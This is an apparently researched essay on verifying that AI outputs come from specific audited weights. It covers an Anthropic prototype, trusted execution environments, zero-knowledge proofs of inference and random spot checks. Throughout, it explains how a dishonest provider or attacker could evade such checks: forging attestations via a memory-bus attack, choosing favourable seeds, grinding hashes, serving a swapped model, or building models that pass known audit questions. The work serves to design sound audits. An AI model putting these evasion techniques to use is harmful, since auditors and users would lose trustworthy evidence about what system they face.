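Anthropic gave itself until September 30, 2026, to build a prototype for linking signed outputs to specific weights, a goal it called provable inference. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of its earlier safety targets, explains that the company was worried about sophisticated attackers who might modify its models after training.

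On October 19, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported that the company had broadly achieved this goal. The prototype runs on production inference, which serves real requests, and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all of its internal token traffic. The signing has already exposed one fault, which the company describes as extremely rare and benign.

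Anthropic has not explained how the prototype checks the weights. It now calls the project "inference verification" because the old name suggested too narrow an approach to making sure that nobody has tampered with a model's output. The prototype could use protected hardware, recompute a sample of the answers or do something else.

Anthropic also doesn't say what share of production answers the prototype checks. It says it signs all internal token traffic, but a signature alone doesn't identify the weights. The company doesn't offer customers or auditors any signatures, keys or attestations that they could check themselves.

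The prototype is good evidence that a leading developer can check the weights behind at least some of its live traffic. It could help Anthropic answer the evaluator's question in September, but she would have to trust the company to report the result truthfully. Anthropic built it to protect itself from attackers, whereas she needs evidence that would be reliable even if the developer were dishonest.

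Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), which accompanies a report written with Pattern Labs, describes an earlier design that does use protected hardware. A small loader program in an isolated virtual machine decrypts the weights and prompts and passes them to the chips that run the model. A security module measures the loader as it starts, and a separate key server releases the decryption keys only if the measurement is correct.

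This design, which Anthropic presented as an early sketch, is meant to keep weights and user data secret. Most of the serving software stays outside the protected area, where engineers can change it freely. That is acceptable for secrecy, but an auditor would also need to know that this software hadn't sent the request to a different model or changed the settings. Anthropic is exploring versions in which outside parties check the trusted code and run their own key servers. An auditor with such a server could withhold the key unless the loader reported the March hash.

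### Trusting the manufacturer and the host

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer's certificate for the chip. If a fake chip were certified because the manufacturer was dishonest, had its keys stolen or came under government pressure, the provider could forge every later link in the attestation chain. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several vendors, so that each party can choose which one to trust. But a flaw in any one of those TEEs could leak the weights.

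Physical access is a more immediate problem. Imamura cites an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers tapped the connection between a processor and its memory using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They extracted the keys that sign attestations, and anyone with those keys can forge an attestation. Intel (2025) responded that such physical attacks remain outside the scope of its protections.

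TEEs work best when the people with physical access have no reason to cheat, but in an audit the developer under suspicion may own the machines. Imamura therefore recommends a neutral host, such as a cloud company that keeps its data centers closed to both sides. A cloud company that had invested in the developer might not be neutral enough. For a reference run, the parties could use one machine in a place they both trust, which is much easier than moving a whole service there.

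### Models that need several machines

*AViD Workshop 2026* concluded in May that confidential computing was typically not yet practical for the most powerful models because of their size. The largest machine that Yin and Wang tested has eight Blackwell chips with about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. A two-terabyte model would fit but leave little memory for users' conversations.

A larger model has to run on several machines that constantly exchange data. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this case and consider it harder to protect. Attestation can be incomplete even within one machine. On the system that Yin and Wang tested, the host controls the switches that connect the graphics chips, and the attestation doesn't cover the switches' control software or routing tables.

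Some developers also use chips without full support for confidential computing, as Anthropic acknowledged in 2025. A developer that serves one model on several kinds of chip might be able to attest only part of its traffic.

### Routing outside the protected area

If the router, the classifiers and the software that adds system prompts or search results all run outside the TEE, the attestation covers only the last stage of a request.

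Signed answers can still reveal some of what happened earlier. If the router sends a request to a different model, the answer will have a different hash or no valid signature. If another program adds a hidden prompt, the signed input won't match what the user sent, though she may not be able to tell what was added. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the router in a TEE, so that outsiders can check its code too.

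Since the evaluator's finding about malware covers the classifiers as well as the weights, the TEE should measure both. If the developer removed a classifier, the hash of the weights would still match, but the finding might no longer hold.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* raises a similar concern about companies that secretly change a model's behavior while it is running. It suggests that developers publish a "system spec" describing how the whole system behaves, rather than the model alone, and that outside verification should probably follow. To verify the spec, an auditor would need attested hashes of the classifiers, system prompt and routing rules as well as the weights. The auditor would also need the new hash and a chance to test the new version each time the developer updated a classifier.

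## Cryptographic proofs of inference

An auditor who relies on attestation has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, she could avoid trusting either. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here it would show that a given answer was produced by weights the provider has committed to, while keeping the weights themselves secret.

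### What the provider proves

The provider begins by publishing a commitment C to its weights. Like a hash, C prevents the provider from changing the weights later. The provider also mixes in a secret random string, so that C reveals nothing about them. When a user sends a prompt, the provider returns an answer and a proof. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the relation between them as

y = F(W, x, r)

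W is the weights, x the prompt, r the seed of the random draws, and y the answer. F is the complete calculation, from reading the prompt to drawing the last token. The provider proves that it knows weights that satisfy this equation and match C.

The user can see C, x, r, y and the rules that make up F. The weights and all the intermediate values stay hidden. Some systems hide more. In *NanoZK* (2026), for example, the prompt is part of the secret input. An auditor needs the prompt to be public, because otherwise the proof would show only that some prompt led to the answer.

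The verifier doesn't run the model. To see how she can check a calculation without repeating it, take matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's arithmetic. Suppose the provider claims that multiplying A by B gives M:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], M = [19 22; 43 50]

To check the provider's claim that AB = M, the auditor picks a random vector v, such as (1, 2), and multiplies both sides by it. Bv is (17, 23), so A(Bv) is (63, 143). Mv is also (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the provider had changed the 22 in M's first row to 23, the first entry of Mv would be 65, and she would reject the claim. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, computing the full product takes a billion multiplications, while this check takes three million. If she draws each entry of v from a billion numbers after the provider has fixed M, a wrong product passes at most one time in a billion.

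Proof systems extend this idea to the whole model. Commitments replace the matrices, so the verifier sees only a few masked values at randomly chosen points. Most systems compute the random challenge by hashing everything the provider has sent so far, which makes the proof a file that anyone can check later.

Some proofs of inference are not zero-knowledge. Solberg's system, Sable, reveals some values from the computation, and about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. Sable currently suits open-weight models.

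### Fixing the randomness

The provider must not be able to choose the seed. Suppose the model complies with a dangerous request 10% of the time. If the provider could try three seeds and choose which answer to submit, it could submit a refusal with a valid proof unless the model complied on all three, which would happen 0.1% of the time.

Solberg therefore derives the seed from a nonce that the client supplies. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) has the provider commit to a sampling rule and a secret key, then uses one nonce from the client and one from the provider. Song acknowledges that the provider could still try several nonces of its own. An auditor could prevent this by making the provider commit to its nonce before she reveals hers.

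FlashProve, a recent Anthropic system that Song's proposal builds on, doesn't check sampling. As Solberg describes it, the default proof covers a single token, the model's top choice after the text so far. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. A reply that the provider had cut short would still pass this check.

### The model that the proof describes

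A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right result, which ordinary inference lacks because of rounding. Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses only integers, which changes the model's behavior. In Solberg's main test, on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the integer version chose the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For two newer Qwen models, the integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

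The integer and ordinary versions can score similarly but refuse different requests, so the evaluator should audit the integer version, and the provider would have to serve that version to the public. If she audited the ordinary version in March, the provider usually couldn't prove her transcripts, because one different token changes everything after it.

Song tries to avoid the problem by leaving the serving software unchanged. The provider records intermediate values while the ordinary model runs, then proves that randomly chosen pieces of the computation are correct to within normal rounding error. But at the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation or half of the tokens wrong and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, or about 6.6 times as much proving work.

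Song's main complete test used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds on a GPU. Song's argument that this version of the system hides the weights is also not yet finished.

### Linking the proof to an audit

A valid proof in September shows that the weights behind C can produce the service's answer. As with an attested hash, the evaluator's findings carry over only if she audited the same weights.

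South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, showed how to link a test score to a model's weights. The provider gives a proof with each answer to the test questions, and each proof contains the hash of the weights. Anyone can check that the same weights produced all the answers, then recompute the score. A user who later receives an answer with a proof containing the same hash knows that the model with that score can produce it.

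South and colleagues imagine a vendor who fine-tunes a model to be safer, reports the results, and then serves the original because it performs better. With their method, the vendor couldn't produce matching proofs for the original model's answers. They demonstrated it on very small models. The slowest, a language model with about 250,000 parameters, took 46 minutes per proof and needed a separate proof for every generated token.

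In March, the developer would publish C and prove each answer in the evaluator's audit. If the service's answers in September came with valid proofs under the same C, they would be as useful to her as attested answers, and she would not have to trust any hardware. A developer unwilling to prove its public answers could prove only a set of reference outputs.

The commitment also has to cover everything the finding depends on. Song includes hidden system prompts but leaves external classifiers out of the first version, so the classifiers would need a separate commitment.

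### When the provider knows the test in advance

An audit with valid proofs can still mislead if the provider sees the questions before committing to a model, because the provider can then build one that does well on those questions and badly on others. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) describes models that passed an audit with over 99% accuracy but scored below 30% on new data of the same kind. The proofs were valid because the certified model and the deployed model were the same.

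The study found six of nine published certification schemes at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six are vulnerable if the auditor uses a public dataset, which their papers allow. Comparing the training data with the audit data didn't reliably expose the manipulation, because a provider could make the two look statistically alike. The main experiments used decision trees and tables of personal data, with only preliminary tests on neural networks. The same logical gap exists for large language models, but the experiments don't show how far a developer could exploit it.

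The remedy is for the provider to commit to the model before the auditor draws random test questions, and then to prove its answers. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t. She accepts the model if its rate on n questions is at most t + δ, where δ is a margin for sampling error. The chance of accepting a model whose true rate is above t + 2δ is then at most

2 exp(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 questions and a margin of two percentage points, the bound is below 0.1%. If t is 5%, she accepts models that score up to 7% and can be confident that the true rate is at most 9%. With 250 questions, she would need a margin of about 8.6 points to keep the bound at 5%.

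The guarantee covers only questions drawn the same way, and each audit needs new questions because the provider has seen the old ones. The remedy also doesn't work for certificates that training protected the privacy of people in the data, because the provider chooses that data and can undermine the protection by duplicating records. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person sign their own record, but leave an efficient version to future work.

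### What proofs cost

*DiFR* reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 986 seconds to compute the commitment for a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, then 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. Proving has become much faster since.

Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, proved complete answers from GPT-2 at about 174 tokens per minute and from Google's Gemma 3 at about 86. A 500-token answer takes about six minutes to prove at the lower speed. Checking a proof took between 1 and 3.7 seconds. They reached 1,855 tokens per minute by dividing the proving work among several machines.

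Systems using a single graphics chip have since handled larger models faster. The table includes figures from the startup Attestable, as reported in noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

| System | Model | Chip | Tokens per second | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 44 | 135 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, 16 billion used per token | Nvidia H100 | 111 | 19 MB |
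| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | Nvidia H100 | 53 | 4 to 8 MiB |

The speeds aren't directly comparable. FlashProve's figure counts all the text the model processes, even though the default proof checks only one new token. Sable proves every generated token, including the random draws, but doesn't hide the weights. Attestable calls its figures alpha results, and as of August it hadn't named its proof system, so outsiders couldn't assess its security.

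Checking Sable's proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core, and Attestable reports a checking time of less than a second. Proving a request of 4,096 tokens with Sable costs about 6.4 cents, so proving 250 reference answers of that length would cost about $16. Proofs for a leading closed model would cost more, but an occasional reference sample seems affordable.

Proving every public answer would take much longer than computing it. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove tokens as to compute them. Song puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to read the same text.

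### Proving a random fraction

A provider can avoid most of the computation that proofs require by proving only some answers. In the version South and colleagues call "predict, then prove", the user gets the answer immediately, the provider keeps the data needed for a proof, and an auditor or user may demand the proof later.

Suppose the provider must prove each answer with probability f, and it has substituted k answers. It escapes detection only if the checks miss all k, so the chance of catching at least one is

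1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

A service that gives a million answers a day could prove a random one in a thousand. At Sable's costs, this would add about 4% to 5% to the computing bill, while proving every answer would multiply the bill by more than 40. If the provider substitutes 3,000 answers in a day, or 0.3% of them, the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. If it substitutes only 100, the chance falls to 9.5%. Random checks can therefore expose routine substitution quickly, but they would probably miss a provider that used another model for a few chosen users. To detect this, those users would have to challenge their own answers.

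As with recomputed reference outputs, the auditor should choose the checks only after the provider has fixed its answers, and the provider must not be able to control the random choice. Song's system uses a hash to choose which pieces of the computation to check, so a dishonest provider could keep changing its data in private until the hash selected only correct pieces. If half of the computation is wrong, 105 random pieces all pass with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, which raises the provider's chance of passing to about 2⁻⁴¹. If the auditor drew the pieces herself, the provider would get only one attempt, and checking 20 pieces would bring its chance of passing below one in a million.

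Proving only a sample of the pieces of an answer's computation doesn't reduce the time proportionally, because the provider still has to record the whole computation. In a test of *Seal, Then Sample* on the small model TinyLlama, proving seven of 47 pieces (15%) took 22% as long as proving all of them.

### A lighter check

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a few of the model's neurons. The provider commits to the weights and to the value of every neuron. The verifier picks a random output neuron and recomputes its value from the neurons that feed into it. She then picks one of those neurons and repeats the check until she reaches the input.

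Suppose a neuron computes 2 times one input minus another. If the inputs are 0.5 and 0.3, its value should be 0.7. A substitute model with a weight of 1.8 instead of 2 would give 0.6, and the check would fail. Following a path back to the input works better than checking isolated neurons, because the differences between models appeared mostly in the later layers.

In experiments on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the method always caught models that behaved very differently from the committed one. It also withstood several attempts to forge the internal values. But the provider has to reveal some weights and neuron values, which a closed-model developer may refuse to do. The proofs are also somewhat larger than those of the slower systems.

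The security guarantee is also weaker. Anchuri and colleagues prove that the method can detect a substitute model under certain conditions, including that the substitute's outputs differ substantially from the committed model's. They leave open how to protect against a provider that cheats in arbitrary ways. Repeated checks and financial penalties could still deter a reseller from routinely using a cheaper model, but the guarantee might not cover a closely related substitute.
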